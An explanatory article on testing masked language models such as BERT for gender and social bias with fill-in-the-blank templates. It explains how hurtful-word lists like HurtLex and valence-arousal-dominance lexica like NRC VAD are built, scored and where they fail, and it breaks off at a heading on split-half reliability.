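# Measuring bias in language model completions with toxicity and valence-arousal-dominance lexica

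## Masked language models, sentence templates and word lists

A masked language model is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Given the sentence "The woman dreams of being a ___", it ranks candidate words for the blank. To test for social bias, researchers run the same sentence with "woman" and with "man", look up the resulting words in a lexicon (a list in which each word has a label or a number), and compare the results. Some lexica mark words as hurtful, while others rate words for valence, arousal and dominance, or roughly how pleasant, active and powerful their associations are.

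The best-known masked model is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained at Google on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of these with a placeholder, and adjusted the model to recover the originals. Psychologists have given people the same exercise, called the cloze test, since the 1950s. Nobody labels the training text. The model learns whatever regularities help it predict the missing tokens, including some in how people write about women and men.

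### How the model fills a blank

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the calculation. The model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, for each position. Call the vector at the blank *h*. The model also stores a vector *e* for every entry in its vocabulary. Multiplying *h* with the vector of an entry *w* gives a raw score *u*(*w*), and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

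P(*w*) = exp(*u*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*u*(*v*)), where the sum runs over every entry *v* in the vocabulary.

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Every vocabulary entry therefore gets some probability, however absurd it would be in the sentence, so testers look at how high an insult ranks rather than whether the model could ever fill a blank with it. They sort the vocabulary by probability and keep the top K entries. *HONEST* (Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, 2021) used K = 1, 5 and 20.

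These K completions are alternative words for the same blank, not running text. Once the top K are chosen, the usual lexicon scores don't use their probabilities, so a word with a probability of 30% counts as much as one with 0.2%. This can matter a good deal with K = 20, because a model may put most of its probability on the first few words.

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and the method that builds it keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) explains that a modest vocabulary keeps the softmax sum manageable. However, the model fills each blank with a single entry, so it cannot produce a word that has been split. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "the service focuses on ___ audio". BERT's vocabulary splits "lossless" into "loss" and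 "less", so the model can produce the word only if someone specifies two blanks in advance.

A test with a single blank will miss any insult that the vocabulary splits, because the insult cannot enter the top K as a whole word. *PMI-Masking* (2020) reports an average of only 1.08 tokens per word over the training text with a vocabulary of this size, but common words dominate that average, and many insults are not common. Feng and colleagues compared BERT with three English models they had trained, with vocabularies of 500,000, one million and about 1.9 million whole words. They hid words in Wikipedia passages and counted how often each model's first guess was right. On the most frequent words, BERT was right 59% of the time and the million-word model 61%. On words that occur between 3 and 300 times in a reference corpus, BERT was right 6% of the time and the million-word model 28%. BERT was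 never right on rarer words.

A masked language model can also return word pieces and punctuation marks as completions, since both are in its vocabulary. In *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models*, Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein (2023) gave a multilingual version of BERT the Slovak for "The woman is a ___" and got "dr", "sv" and "sp". For "The men enjoy ___", the model returned three word endings. They then used only models trained on a single language.

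Multilingual models are probably more prone to this because one vocabulary has to cover a hundred languages, which leaves fewer whole words for each. *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (2019) checked the model's guesses by hand and found that it predicted masked function words well but failed on content words made of many pieces. This matters for templates because their blanks are meant to be filled with content words. A partial remedy is to exclude every piece that can only continue a word, as *How Adults Understand What Young Children Say* (2022) did in a study of child speech. That removes endings such as "-ing", but not fragments that can begin a word.

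### Templates and identity terms

A template has a slot for an identity term, followed by a predicate and a blank. In "The woman dreams of being a ___", the identity term is "woman" and the predicate is "dreams of being a". Nozza and colleagues combined 28 identity terms, half male and half female, with 15 templates to make 420 sentences in each of six languages. Native speakers checked that the sentences were correct and reasonably natural. Martinková and colleagues added neutral subjects such as "person" and non-binary ones such as "non-binary person".

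As in a controlled experiment, the model and the rest of the sentence stay the same between runs, so any difference in the completions has to come from the identity term. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such test sets counterfactual in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*. They add that templates achieve this control by limiting linguistic variety, so a gap found in fifteen stock sentences may not hold in ordinary prose.

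Even in this controlled setting, "non-binary person" differs from "man" in length and in how often it occurs in text, as well as in the group it names, and the test cannot separate the effects of these differences. In many languages, the rest of the sentence also changes with the subject. The French for "is known as a" is "est connue comme une" after a feminine subject and "est connu comme un" after a masculine one. The article alone steers the model towards feminine or masculine nouns, so grammar and stereotype both contribute to the difference in completions.

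The identity term might also have too little effect. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model on Dutch and gave it sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). They found the direction in the model's vectors that best separates female from male words, and checked whether the word for the profession fell on the female or male side. The vector for a stereotypically male job often stayed on the male side even though the sentence was about a woman. This result concerns internal vectors, so it bears on template tests of completions only indirectly. If something similar holds for completions, a small gap between "woman" and "man" could mean that the model hardly used the identity term, rather than that it has no stereotypes.

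### From completions to a score

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Write the templates, for example "The X is known as a ___".
2. Insert the identity terms in place of X.
3. Run each sentence through the model and keep the top K completions.
4. Look each completion up in the lexicon.
5. Turn the results into one score per group, and compare the groups.

This invented example uses one template, two identity terms and K = 5. The ratings measure power on a scale from 0 to 1.

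| Identity term | Top five completions | Words on a hurtful-word list | Ratings in a graded lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | singer, witch, nurse, flirt, dr | witch, flirt | singer 0.5, witch 0.4, nurse 0.3 (no entry for flirt or dr) |
| man | hero, thief, leader, singer, doctor | thief | hero 0.9, thief 0.4, leader 0.9, singer 0.5, doctor 0.8 |

With a yes/no lexicon such as HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words, one can only count matches. Two of the five completions for "woman" are on the list and one of the five for "man", so the scores are 40% and 20%. A graded lexicon gives each word a number, so one can take an average, here 0.40 for "woman" and 0.70 for "man", or calculate the share of words above a cut-off. The largest graded lexicon for English is the NRC VAD Lexicon, which according to *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) has ratings for about 20,000 terms.

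A list of insults contains neither "nurse" nor "leader", but a lexicon that rates words for power scores them far apart. The list can identify a word as a slur, which ratings of pleasantness or power cannot do. Neither kind of lexicon takes account of the sentence in which a word appears. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (2020), a guide for users of such lists, warns against drawing conclusions about any single sentence from the associations of its words. The scores are meant to be totalled over hundreds of completions, so the table above is too small to serve as evidence.

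Coverage is the share of completions that have an entry in the lexicon. In the example, the graded lexicon covers 60% of the completions for "woman" and all of those for "man". The gap between the groups depends on how the missing words, "flirt" and "dr", are handled, even though the model's output stays the same. Leaving them out gives the average of 0.40 above and a gap of 0.30. Counting them as zero lowers the average for "woman" to 0.24 and widens the gap to 0.46. Giving them the midpoint of the scale, 0.5, narrows the gap to 0.26. Leaving words out is the natural choice, but it is safe only if the missing words resemble the listed ones, and do so equally for both groups.

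With a yes/no list the same problem is harder to spot. A list of hurtful words omits harmless ones, so an absent word may be harmless or may be an insult the compilers missed. The score that Nozza and colleagues use treats both as not hurtful. In one case they report, this affects the sexes differently. The Italian list has "buffone" and "cretino" (clown, moron) but lacks the feminine forms "buffona" and "cretina", so the same insult is counted as hurtful in the masculine form but not in the feminine.

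Word fragments also count as harmless completions if they are not on the list. "Dr" is one example, and excluding it from the completions raises the figure for "woman" from 40% to 50%. A model that returned only word endings and commas would get a perfect score, so it seems sensible to read some of the completions before trusting a low number.

### Bias as a difference between groups

In this kind of test, bias means a difference between groups in the score of their completions. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, give the general form. Take some measure M of the model's output and two groups G and G′. The model meets the standard of group fairness if

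|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

for some small tolerance ε. For a lexicon test, M is the share of hurtful completions or the average rating.

Here, the overall level of hurtful words measures toxicity, and only the gap between groups measures bias. A model that insulted everybody equally would therefore be toxic but, in this sense, unbiased. Not all papers make this distinction. Martinková and colleagues take a high overall share of hurtful words as a sign of high bias in itself, although they also compare the genders.

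Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power, a definition that *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) also adopts. A gap in lexicon scores can show unequal treatment or outcomes, but evidence that the gap reflects a history of unequal power has to come from knowledge of the society, not from the model. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) defines gender bias as systematic unequal treatment based on gender. Because one odd completion doesn't show that a difference is systematic, this definition is a good reason to use many templates.

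Other tests on masked models are stricter. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes a family of measures under which a fair model should give nearly the same probabilities to the same words whichever group the sentence names. DisCo, an early example, counts how many of the top three completions differ between groups. Such measures penalise any difference, including "mother" after "woman" and "father" after "man". Gallegos and colleagues object that some associations carry real knowledge about a group and are not stereotypes. A lexicon test is more lenient because the words can differ completely as long as their scores agree, but it misses any stereotype that its word list does not capture.

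The harm here is mostly representational, meaning it comes from how a group is portrayed, for instance through slurs or demeaning stereotypes. Researchers distinguish this from allocational harm, where people lose a job or a service because of the system's output.

### Masked models beside generative ones

Masked models suited these tests because they were trained to fill in blanks. They return a ranked list of single words, which a tester can look up directly, and a trained model gives the same ranking every time. The tests need some adaptation for generative models such as GPT-2, which write text from left to right. Nozza and colleagues gave GPT-2 each sentence up to the blank and let it continue, which could produce several words. They counted a completion as hurtful if any of those words was on the list. A longer completion has more chances to contain a listed word, so the figures are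 not comparable with BERT's.

In 2026, the systems that write text for people are generative models. Jurafsky and Martin state that masked models are not used for generation. Masked models are used to interpret text, for example by classifying it or picking out names. They also tend to be much smaller. XLM-RoBERTa, a large multilingual masked model, has about 550 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the generative model Llama 3 has 405 billion.

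Researchers still test masked language models for bias. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) examined BERT and three related models using the probabilities they assign to masked words, and *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) tested two models for Maltese with the template "[X] works as a ___". But hardly anyone outside research reads a masked model's top twenty words for a blank. Researchers use these completions to probe what associations the model has learned, and any harm from those associations will mostly come through other systems built on the model, such as classifiers.

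## How words come to be labelled as hurtful

In the tests by Nozza and colleagues, a completion counts as hurtful if it appears in HurtLex. This lexicon started as *Le parole per ferire* ("words to hurt"), a list that the Italian linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled in 2016 for a parliamentary committee on intolerance, racism and hate. *Hurtlex* (2018) describes how Bassignana, Basile and Patti turned the list into a lexicon in 53 languages. People judged the Italian words, but software produced the entries in the other languages, and many of the errors later users found come from the translation.

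### De Mauro's 17 categories

De Mauro's list has more than 1,000 words. Some are plainly offensive, such as slurs, and some express a stereotype about a vulnerable group. Others are neutral words that speakers can turn into insults, for example by calling a person an animal. De Mauro sorted them all into 17 categories:

| Category | Share of the list |
|---|---|
| Derogatory words | 26.7% |
| Animals | 9.9% |
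| Professions and occupations | 7.5% |
| Words with potential negative connotations | 7.3% |
| Male genitalia | 7.1% |
| Moral and behavioural defects | 7.0% |
| Cognitive disabilities and diversity | 6.0% |
| Prostitution | 5.0% |
| The seven deadly sins | 4.8% |
| Ethnic slurs | 3.9% |
| Crime and immoral behaviour | 3.3% |
| Female genitalia | 2.8% |
| Homosexuality | 2.8% |
| Physical disabilities and diversity | 2.1% |
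| Plants | 1.5% |
| Social and economic disadvantage | 1.5% |
| Places and their inhabitants | 0.8% |

This idea of a hurtful word covers more than swear words. It includes "terrorism" and "stealing", which name something bad but are not insults.

### From Italian words to 53 languages

Bassignana and colleagues first removed duplicates and ten words that belong to idioms, such as "crocodile" from "crocodile tears", which left 1,072 words. They then looked up each one in BabelNet, a dictionary in which every sense of a word has its own entry with equivalents in many languages. Software can translate a word by collecting the equivalents from an entry, but the right sense has to be chosen first.

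The Italian word "finocchio" has at least three senses in BabelNet: a station on Line C of the Rome metro, the vegetable fennel, and an offensive term for a gay man. Translating all three would add words for a metro station and a vegetable to every other language's list of hurtful words. The team therefore labelled the senses by hand before translating any of them. They marked the station as "not offensive", the slur as "offensive", and the vegetable as "neutral", a label for senses that are harmless in themselves but linked to an offensive use.

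Two experts labelled the same 200 senses with these three classes and agreed on 87.6% of them. After discussing the results, the team split the neutral class in two. "Not literally pejorative" covers harmless senses that people use as insults by metaphor or a similar shift in meaning. "Negative connotation" covers senses that are clearly negative but not necessarily insulting, such as the main senses of "criminal". Two other experts then labelled the lexicon with the four classes and agreed on only 61% of the items. Part of this drop is expected, because two people agree by chance less often when they have more options.

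The experts disagreed mostly over distinctions that decide what goes in the lexicon. In 43% of the disagreements (about 17% of all items), one expert chose "not offensive" and the other "not literally pejorative", so they differed on whether the sense belonged in the lexicon at all. Another 25% (about 10% of all items) were between "negative connotation" and "offensive". The paper gives no rule for settling these cases.

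### The conservative and inclusive versions

Bassignana and colleagues discarded the senses marked "not offensive" and made two versions from the rest. The conservative version contains translations of the offensive senses only. The inclusive version adds translations of senses in the two intermediate classes. For "finocchio", the conservative English list should contain only English slurs for gay men, while the inclusive one should also contain "fennel", which is not an insult in English. BabelNet also supplies synonyms, so the lists grow in translation. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, count 8,228 entries in English HurtLex, nearly eight times the number of Italian words it started from.

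The inclusive version contains every word in the conservative version and adds more, so switching to it can raise a score but never lower it. The increase may differ between groups. Suppose a model gives ten completions for "woman" and ten for "man", and the conservative version contains one word from each set. Both groups score 10%. If the inclusive version contains three more of the completions for "man" but no more of those for "woman", the gap becomes 30 percentage points, although the model's output is the same.

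An HONEST score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the HurtLex version. Hugging Face's *HONEST score*, a public program for the calculation, keeps only the conservative entries of HurtLex 1.2. Even the English entries on this list must include "politician", judging by two samples in the program's documentation. The first sample has twelve English completions and scores 0.167, which means two matches. The second replaces "politician" with "father" and has only one match.

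### A check against Italian tweets

Bassignana and colleagues looked for the Italian words in 6,008 tweets that another team had collected by searching for keywords about immigration and ethnic minorities. Annotators had marked each tweet for hate speech and graded its aggressiveness and offensiveness as none, weak or strong. Words from the crime category appeared in 45% of the tweets, although they make up only 3% of De Mauro's list. Words from the general derogatory category, the largest on the list, appeared in 8%.

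"Thief", "terrorism" and "stealing" became much rarer as the tweets grew more aggressive, offensive or hateful, while "bastard" became more common as the tweets grew more offensive. The paper suggests that the first three words are negative but not swear words. In tweets about immigration, they are also topic words, which people use when they discuss the news. A high share of HurtLex matches in such a collection would be a poor indication of how hostile it is.

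This result probably overstates the problem for templates, because "The woman is a thief" accuses someone, while a tweet about a theft may not. But it shows that the most frequent matches can come from the least insulting categories, so breaking a score down by category is useful before comparing groups.

HurtLex did better as one input to a trained classifier. A team from the University of Turin used its categories in a 2018 competition to identify misogynous tweets, and had the best result in both English and Spanish. The most informative categories were prostitution, genitalia, and physical and mental disability. The team could select the categories that helped identify misogyny and let the classifier learn how much weight to give them, whereas the HONEST score gives every word on the list the same weight.

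### Grading the Italian words

Tontodimamma, Fontanella and colleagues (2022) revised the Italian list in *An Italian lexical resource for incivility detection in online discourses* and replaced the yes/no label with a score. They removed 2,140 terms and added 3,419. The removed terms include the Italian words for "adolescent" and "ideology", English words such as "wuss", and "gallus gallus domesticus", the scientific name of the chicken. They also added masculine, feminine, singular and plural forms, which should supply the feminine insults that Nozza and colleagues found missing.

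Eighty-one people rated 1,238 of the words from 1 to 5, or 0 if they found a word inoffensive. The team dropped 66 words that at least a quarter of the raters had marked 0, and changed the remaining zeros to 1s. They did not average the ratings. An average would ignore that a 4 means less from someone who gives most words a 4 than from someone who rarely goes above 2.

The team used item response theory instead, a family of statistical models best known from exams. An exam model estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is, both from the same answers. Here the words take the place of the pupils and the raters take the place of the questions. Each word *i* has an unknown level of offensiveness θ*ᵢ*. Each rater *j* has a weight α*ⱼ*, which expresses how closely the ratings follow the words' offensiveness, and four thresholds γ*ⱼ*,₁ to γ*ⱼ*,₄, which mark where the rater moves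 from one level to the next. The probability that rater *j* gives word *i* the level *c* is

P(*Xᵢⱼ* = *c*) = Φ(α*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ* − γ*ⱼ*,*c*₋₁) − Φ(α*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ* − γ*ⱼ*,*c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The outermost thresholds, γ*ⱼ*,₀ and γ*ⱼ*,₅, are minus and plus infinity, so the five probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a word has θ = 1.5 and two raters, Anna and Bruno, both have a weight of 1. Anna's thresholds are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and Bruno's are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so Bruno takes offence less easily. Anna's most likely rating is 4 and Bruno's is 3, each with a probability of 38%. Under the model, these two ratings can be evidence for the same level of offensiveness, whereas averaging would count them as a disagreement. The team did not know any of these values in advance and estimated them all together from the full table of ratings.

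The raters got the words in two lists, two weeks apart, so the team could check whether each person used the scale the same way both times. The team excluded 20 people whose weight or average threshold had changed and kept 61. The highest-scoring words were mainly sexist slurs. A yes/no count treats these the same as mild insults, so a graded score could change the measured size of a gender gap.

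Raters did not score all of the finished lexicon's 7,920 word forms. Words they did not see got the score of a synonym or of a word with the same root. The team set unrated offensive verbs to 5 and interjections to 6, above the top of the raters' scale. Copying scores between synonyms seems risky, since a clinical term and a vulgar one can share a meaning but differ greatly in how much they offend.

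The scores partly separated real comments by offensiveness. In a set of tweets about migrants, they rose from inoffensive to weakly offensive to strongly offensive tweets. Three general sentiment lexica failed to distinguish these groups. Adding the scores to an Italian BERT classifier for hate speech raised its accuracy on all three test sets, but by only 0.6 to 3 percentage points. On one set, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are hate speech with the share of hate speech that is flagged, fell slightly.

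A word's score also depends on the rating method. Tontodimamma, Anzani and Fontanella (2022), in *Comparison of two annotation schemes to derive offensiveness scores in HurtLex*, scored words both on the five-point scale and by best-worst scaling, in which raters pick the most and least offensive words from a small set. Some words received opposite scores under the two methods.

### Cleaning the Greek list

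The Greek list came entirely from translation. In *Cleansing and expanding the HURTLEX(EL) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*, Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022) eventually kept less than a quarter of its 3,114 entries. Of the full list, 384 entries were English or French words, about 194 were meaningless phrases such as "pudding head", and 298 were extra inflected forms of words already listed. Others were grammatical errors, archaic words or plainly harmless words such as "mozzarella". Removing all of these in a first pass left 2,143 entries.

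Four linguistics students then labelled the remaining words as offensive in any context, offensive only in some contexts, or not offensive. Their agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Over three rounds of discussion, the group wrote criteria for what makes a word offensive, and agreement rose to 0.96. The final lexicon has the 737 words that all four accepted, 448 of them offensive in any context and 289 only in some.

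The agreement score of 0.96 shows that people can apply shared criteria consistently. It is weaker evidence that Greek speakers in general would agree, because the annotators had helped to write the criteria. The annotators were all women with a middle to high level of education, and none came from a marginalised group. By the paper's own account, the aim was one consistent standard rather than a range of views.

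Stamou and colleagues also replaced De Mauro's categories with 17 of their own, including religion, politics, and words with a particular history in Greece. Each category has a note on whether its words target individuals, groups or things. The context labels are useful for template tests. The Greek for "plant" is an insult (roughly "nerd") only when it refers to a person, and a common vulgar word for "idiot" is friendly between friends. However, the categories also include the ordinary words for "lesbian", "Jew" and "blind". If a model fills a blank with one of these, a simple count would record a hurtful completion even though the word only names a group.

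Martinková and colleagues audited the Czech, Slovak and Polish versions as well. The project's online repository, *HurtLex*, invites native speakers to submit corrected lists and warns that automatic processing left inflected forms in some of the current ones. Existing tests do not automatically use corrected lists. For example, Hugging Face's program still loads version 1.2 of the Italian list, not the graded revision.

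### Word lists for machine translation

Machine translation researchers have made toxicity lists to catch insults that a system adds to a harmless sentence. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's translation system for 200 languages, includes a list for each one. The lists are short, with an average of 271 entries and a median of 143. They cover profanities, common insults, hate speech, pornographic terms, some words used in bullying and some body parts. Translators made most of the lists from an English one, so insults with no English counterpart can easily be missing.

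In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured how often these lists are wrong. They translated about 473,000 English template sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", and flagged every translation that contained a listed word. For eight target languages, native speakers checked all the flagged sentences, and evaluators checked a sample of the others.

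| Language | Flagged sentences | Flagged but not toxic | Unflagged sentences checked | Missed variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0% | 279 | 0% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0% | 271 | 0% |
| French | 898 | 0.1% | 276 | 2.9% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 0.9% | 279 | 2.5% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 5.9% | 255 | 0% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 35.8% | 273 | 0% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 59.2% | 280 | 0% |
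| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | – | 280 | 0.7% |

The third column is called the false positive rate, but it shows the share of flagged sentences that were harmless. The term usually means the share of harmless sentences that were flagged, which would be tiny here. Even for Persian it would be about 0.1%, because only 427 of some 473,000 translations were wrongly flagged.

The false negative rates in the last column are low, but they cover only missing variants of words already on the lists, such as plurals. The evaluators had instructions to ignore any other word they found toxic, so the rates don't show how many insults the lists lack.

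The share of wrong flags also depends on how much toxicity the text contains. When the team translated ordinary formal sentences into the same eight languages, the lists flagged 37 translations, only 5 of which were toxic. A completion test could have the same problem with a model that rarely insults anyone, since ambiguous words would then make up much of the model's score.

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of what the lists miss. Annotators judged whether short speech recordings in 30 languages were toxic, and the researchers ran the word lists on automatic transcripts of the same recordings. On average, the lists found 35% of the toxic recordings, and 17% of the recordings they flagged were toxic. The English list found 31% of the toxic recordings, and 40% of those it flagged were toxic. The Finnish list found 89%, but only 17% of those it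 flagged were toxic.

These figures are somewhat unfair to the lists, because the transcripts contain errors and a recording could count as toxic for its tone or an implied threat. In most of the languages, the researchers had picked many of the recordings because a list had flagged them. Still, most of the increase from missing under 3% to missing about two thirds probably comes from counting all toxicity instead of variants of listed words.

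In English, flags for common swear words were correct more than 80% of the time. "Stupid" and "fool" produced many flags, most of them wrong, perhaps because native speakers find these words too mild to be toxic. Slurs were usually flagged correctly but accounted for few of the toxic recordings. In a template about a person, "fool" is clearly an insult, so its error rate there should be lower. But a yes/no list doesn't record severity, so it can't show whether "fool" should be counted together with slurs.

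### Lists from 2025 and 2026

Newer lists often reuse older ones. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to rewrite toxic text politely, describes toxic word lists in 15 languages. The lists for eight of these languages, including English, French and Italian, have from a few hundred to a few thousand entries each. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) reports that the compilers gathered such lists from openly available sources, so the lists reflect the standards of the earlier authors.

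Those standards differ a great deal. Franzese and colleagues merged nine English collections, including HurtLex, which together had about 30,000 entries. The merged list had 21,263 entries. It would have been little longer than the largest collection, which has 8,478, if the compilers had agreed on which words are hurtful. Some of the difference comes from scope, since one collection covers only profanity and another only hate speech, but a model's score could still change a lot depending on which list is used.

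Franzese and colleagues looked for words that have both a harmless and a hateful sense. After tidying the merged list and matching it with Wiktionary, they had 6,696 words. At least 2,503 of these, or 37%, had one sense that Wiktionary marks as derogatory or offensive and another that is neutral. The team then used language models and manual checks to cut the list to 19 words whose hateful sense had developed over time, among them "snowflake", "tart" and "pansy". Because two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their selections, the team combined ten runs from each of two models and kept the words that both had found. The 19 words are clear examples rather than a full count of such words.

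In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built a word list that records double meanings. They collected words that Wiktionary labels as derogatory, offensive or vulgar, and kept those that are inherently derogatory towards a group. The list has 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries. Each entry describes the word's harmless and offensive meanings and names the characteristic it targets, such as religion or disability. For instance, the Greek word for "sister" is also a slur for a gay man. When a text contains a listed word, a language model uses the description to determine which meaning applies.

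A language model also did much of the filtering and wrote the descriptions. Two legal experts checked the whole Greek list but only a tenth of the English and French ones, and were satisfied with over 90% of the English and French entries they checked. The Greek list is less than half as long as that of Stamou and colleagues, apparently mainly because it excludes general insults. This narrower scope helps in testing for bias between groups, because a match shows that the word demeans a group and which characteristic it targets. However, the test would miss bias expressed through general insults, such as a model calling women stupid more often than men.

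A fixed list also goes out of date. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) studies newly coined Chinese words, using language models that can search the web for their meaning. To find out which words a model could already explain, the researchers asked it to explain each one and had human annotators judge whether it captured the new sense. Recent slang hardly matters for the original BERT, which was trained on text from 2018 or earlier, but a newer model could fill a blank with an insult that no version of HurtLex contains.

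## How words are rated for valence, arousal and dominance

In the 1950s, psychologists statistically analysed people's judgments and found the dimensions now called valence, arousal and dominance. Later researchers took these dimensions as given and asked people to rate words on them directly. Researchers still dispute how well this works, especially for dominance, the rating most closely related to stereotypes about power.

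### From Osgood's scales to word norms

*Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) traces the dimensions to the psychologist Charles Osgood. His team had people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as large and small, clean and dirty, or brave and cowardly. In one study, 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 such scales. The scales overlap, since people who call something clean will often call it good too. Factor analysis finds these overlaps and replaces the scales with a few combined ones, called factors. In 1957 Osgood's team named the three most important factors evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

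In 1974 Albert Mehrabian and James Russell adapted the three factors to emotion. They called the "corresponding emotional responses" pleasure, arousal and dominance, and later researchers mostly replaced "pleasure" with "valence". Dominance took the place of potency, which describes how strong the thing itself is. Dominance describes how much in control a person feels, so an avalanche is high in potency but low in dominance. Word ratings have since used "dominance" for both meanings.

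The first widely used set of ratings, or norms, was the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Bradley and Lang published in 1999. Undergraduates rated about 1,000 words on nine-point scales for how each word made them feel. In 2013 Warriner and colleagues collected similar ratings online for 13,915 words, with about 20 raters per word.

*Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) presented the NRC VAD Lexicon, named after the National Research Council Canada, where Mohammad works. Its first version covers 20,007 terms, including the words from both earlier sets and about 1,000 that are common in tweets. Mohammad asked raters what a word is associated with, whereas earlier raters had reported how it made them feel.

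### What raters had to judge

For each dimension, Mohammad described the two ends with six or seven words or phrases. The table gives some of them, along with the words that scored highest and lowest.

| Dimension | High end | Low end | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | happiness, satisfaction, hopefulness | unhappiness, annoyance, despair | love, happy, happily | toxic, nightmare, shit |
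| Arousal | activeness, frenzy, alertness | relaxation, sluggishness, sleepiness | abduction, exorcism, homicide | mellow, siesta, napping |
| Dominance | powerful, important, in control | weak, cared-for, guided | powerful, leadership, success | empty, frail, weak |

People easily confuse arousal and dominance with valence. For *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, Mohammad (2025) therefore told raters that neither is about sentiment, and gave examples. A tyrant is negative but strong, while a flower petal is positive but weak. A party is positive and active, a flower is positive and inactive, and a murderer is negative and active.

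Dodds and colleagues point out that "weak" and "guided", both at the low end of the dominance scale, mean quite different things. In a template test, a completion such as "patient" or "daughter" could therefore score low because it suggests someone who receives care, without being insulting.

Raters also saw each word on its own, without a sentence. Mohammad asked them to think of the most common sense, so a word with two very different senses gets a score for only one of them, or a blend. Dodds and colleagues mention "albatross", a bad omen to sailors and a rare triumph in golf. It scores close to average on both valence and dominance.

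### Best-worst scaling

On an ordinary rating scale, one person may give a word a 7 where another gives it a 5, and the same person's ratings may drift over a long session. Mohammad avoided these problems in version 1 by having raters compare words. Each rater saw four words at a time and picked the highest and the lowest on one dimension.

Suppose the four words are "tyrant", "leader", "napkin" and "petal", and a rater picks "tyrant" as the most dominant and "petal" as the least. These two answers give the order of five of the six possible pairs. "Tyrant" is above the other three words, and "leader" and "napkin" are both above "petal". Only the order of "leader" and "napkin" is still unknown, and comparisons with other words will help determine it.

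A program sorted the 20,007 terms into 40,014 random sets of four, so that each term appeared in eight sets. At least six people judged each set, which makes at least 48 judgments per term and dimension. The score is a simple count:

score = (times chosen as highest − times chosen as lowest) / times shown

If raters see "tyrant" 48 times and choose it as the most dominant word 30 times and the least dominant word 3 times, its score is (30 − 3)/48 = 0.56. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Version 1 converts them to a scale from 0 to 1, where "tyrant" would get (0.56 + 1)/2 = 0.78.

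Every judgment names one highest and one lowest word, so the pluses and minuses cancel out over the list. As Dodds and colleagues note, this fixes the average at 0.5. A score of 0.5 therefore means about average for this list, which need not be neutral. If the list had contained a larger share of powerful words, "napkin" would have lost more comparisons and scored lower.

### The seven-point scale in version 2

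In March 2025 Mohammad added about 25,000 words, including "quarantine", "deepfake" and "gaslighting", and about 10,000 phrases to his lexicon, for a total of 55,001 terms. *Breaking Bad* (Mohammad, 2025) gives the total as 55,133, and the difference matches the 132 phrases already in version 1. He also offers machine translations into more than 100 languages. The phrases don't help with template tests, because a masked model fills a blank with a single vocabulary entry.

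Raters gave each new term a rating from 3 (for instance, very positive) to −3 (very negative), with 0 for no association either way, instead of comparing words as before. The score is the average rating divided by 3, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. If eight people rate a word's dominance as 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2.5 and the score is 2.5/3 = 0.83.

Mohammad requested nine raters per term and got about eight on average. Roughly 2% of the questions had answers fixed in advance. He excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong and discarded all their ratings.

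The switch is surprising because Mohammad had argued in 2018 that rating scales produce less consistent results. But as Dodds and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can later extend a list made with rating scales by running an independent study. A best-worst score depends on the other words in the comparison, so researchers would have to compare new words with old ones.

Dodds and colleagues nevertheless declined to use version 2 because it merges scores from two methods. Their objection seems sound, because zero on the scale from −1 to 1 means "average for the list" for an old word and "no association" for a new one. An old word also reaches the top only if it wins nearly every comparison, while a new word reaches it if its raters all choose "very". The new list left out words already in version 1, so there are no shared words to show how the two sets of scores correspond.

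The mixture of rating methods matters for completions mainly if one group's words come more often from the new part of the lexicon, because part of the gap between groups could then come from the rating method. Researchers can check this by recalculating the gap with only the words from version 1.

### What split-half reliability proves

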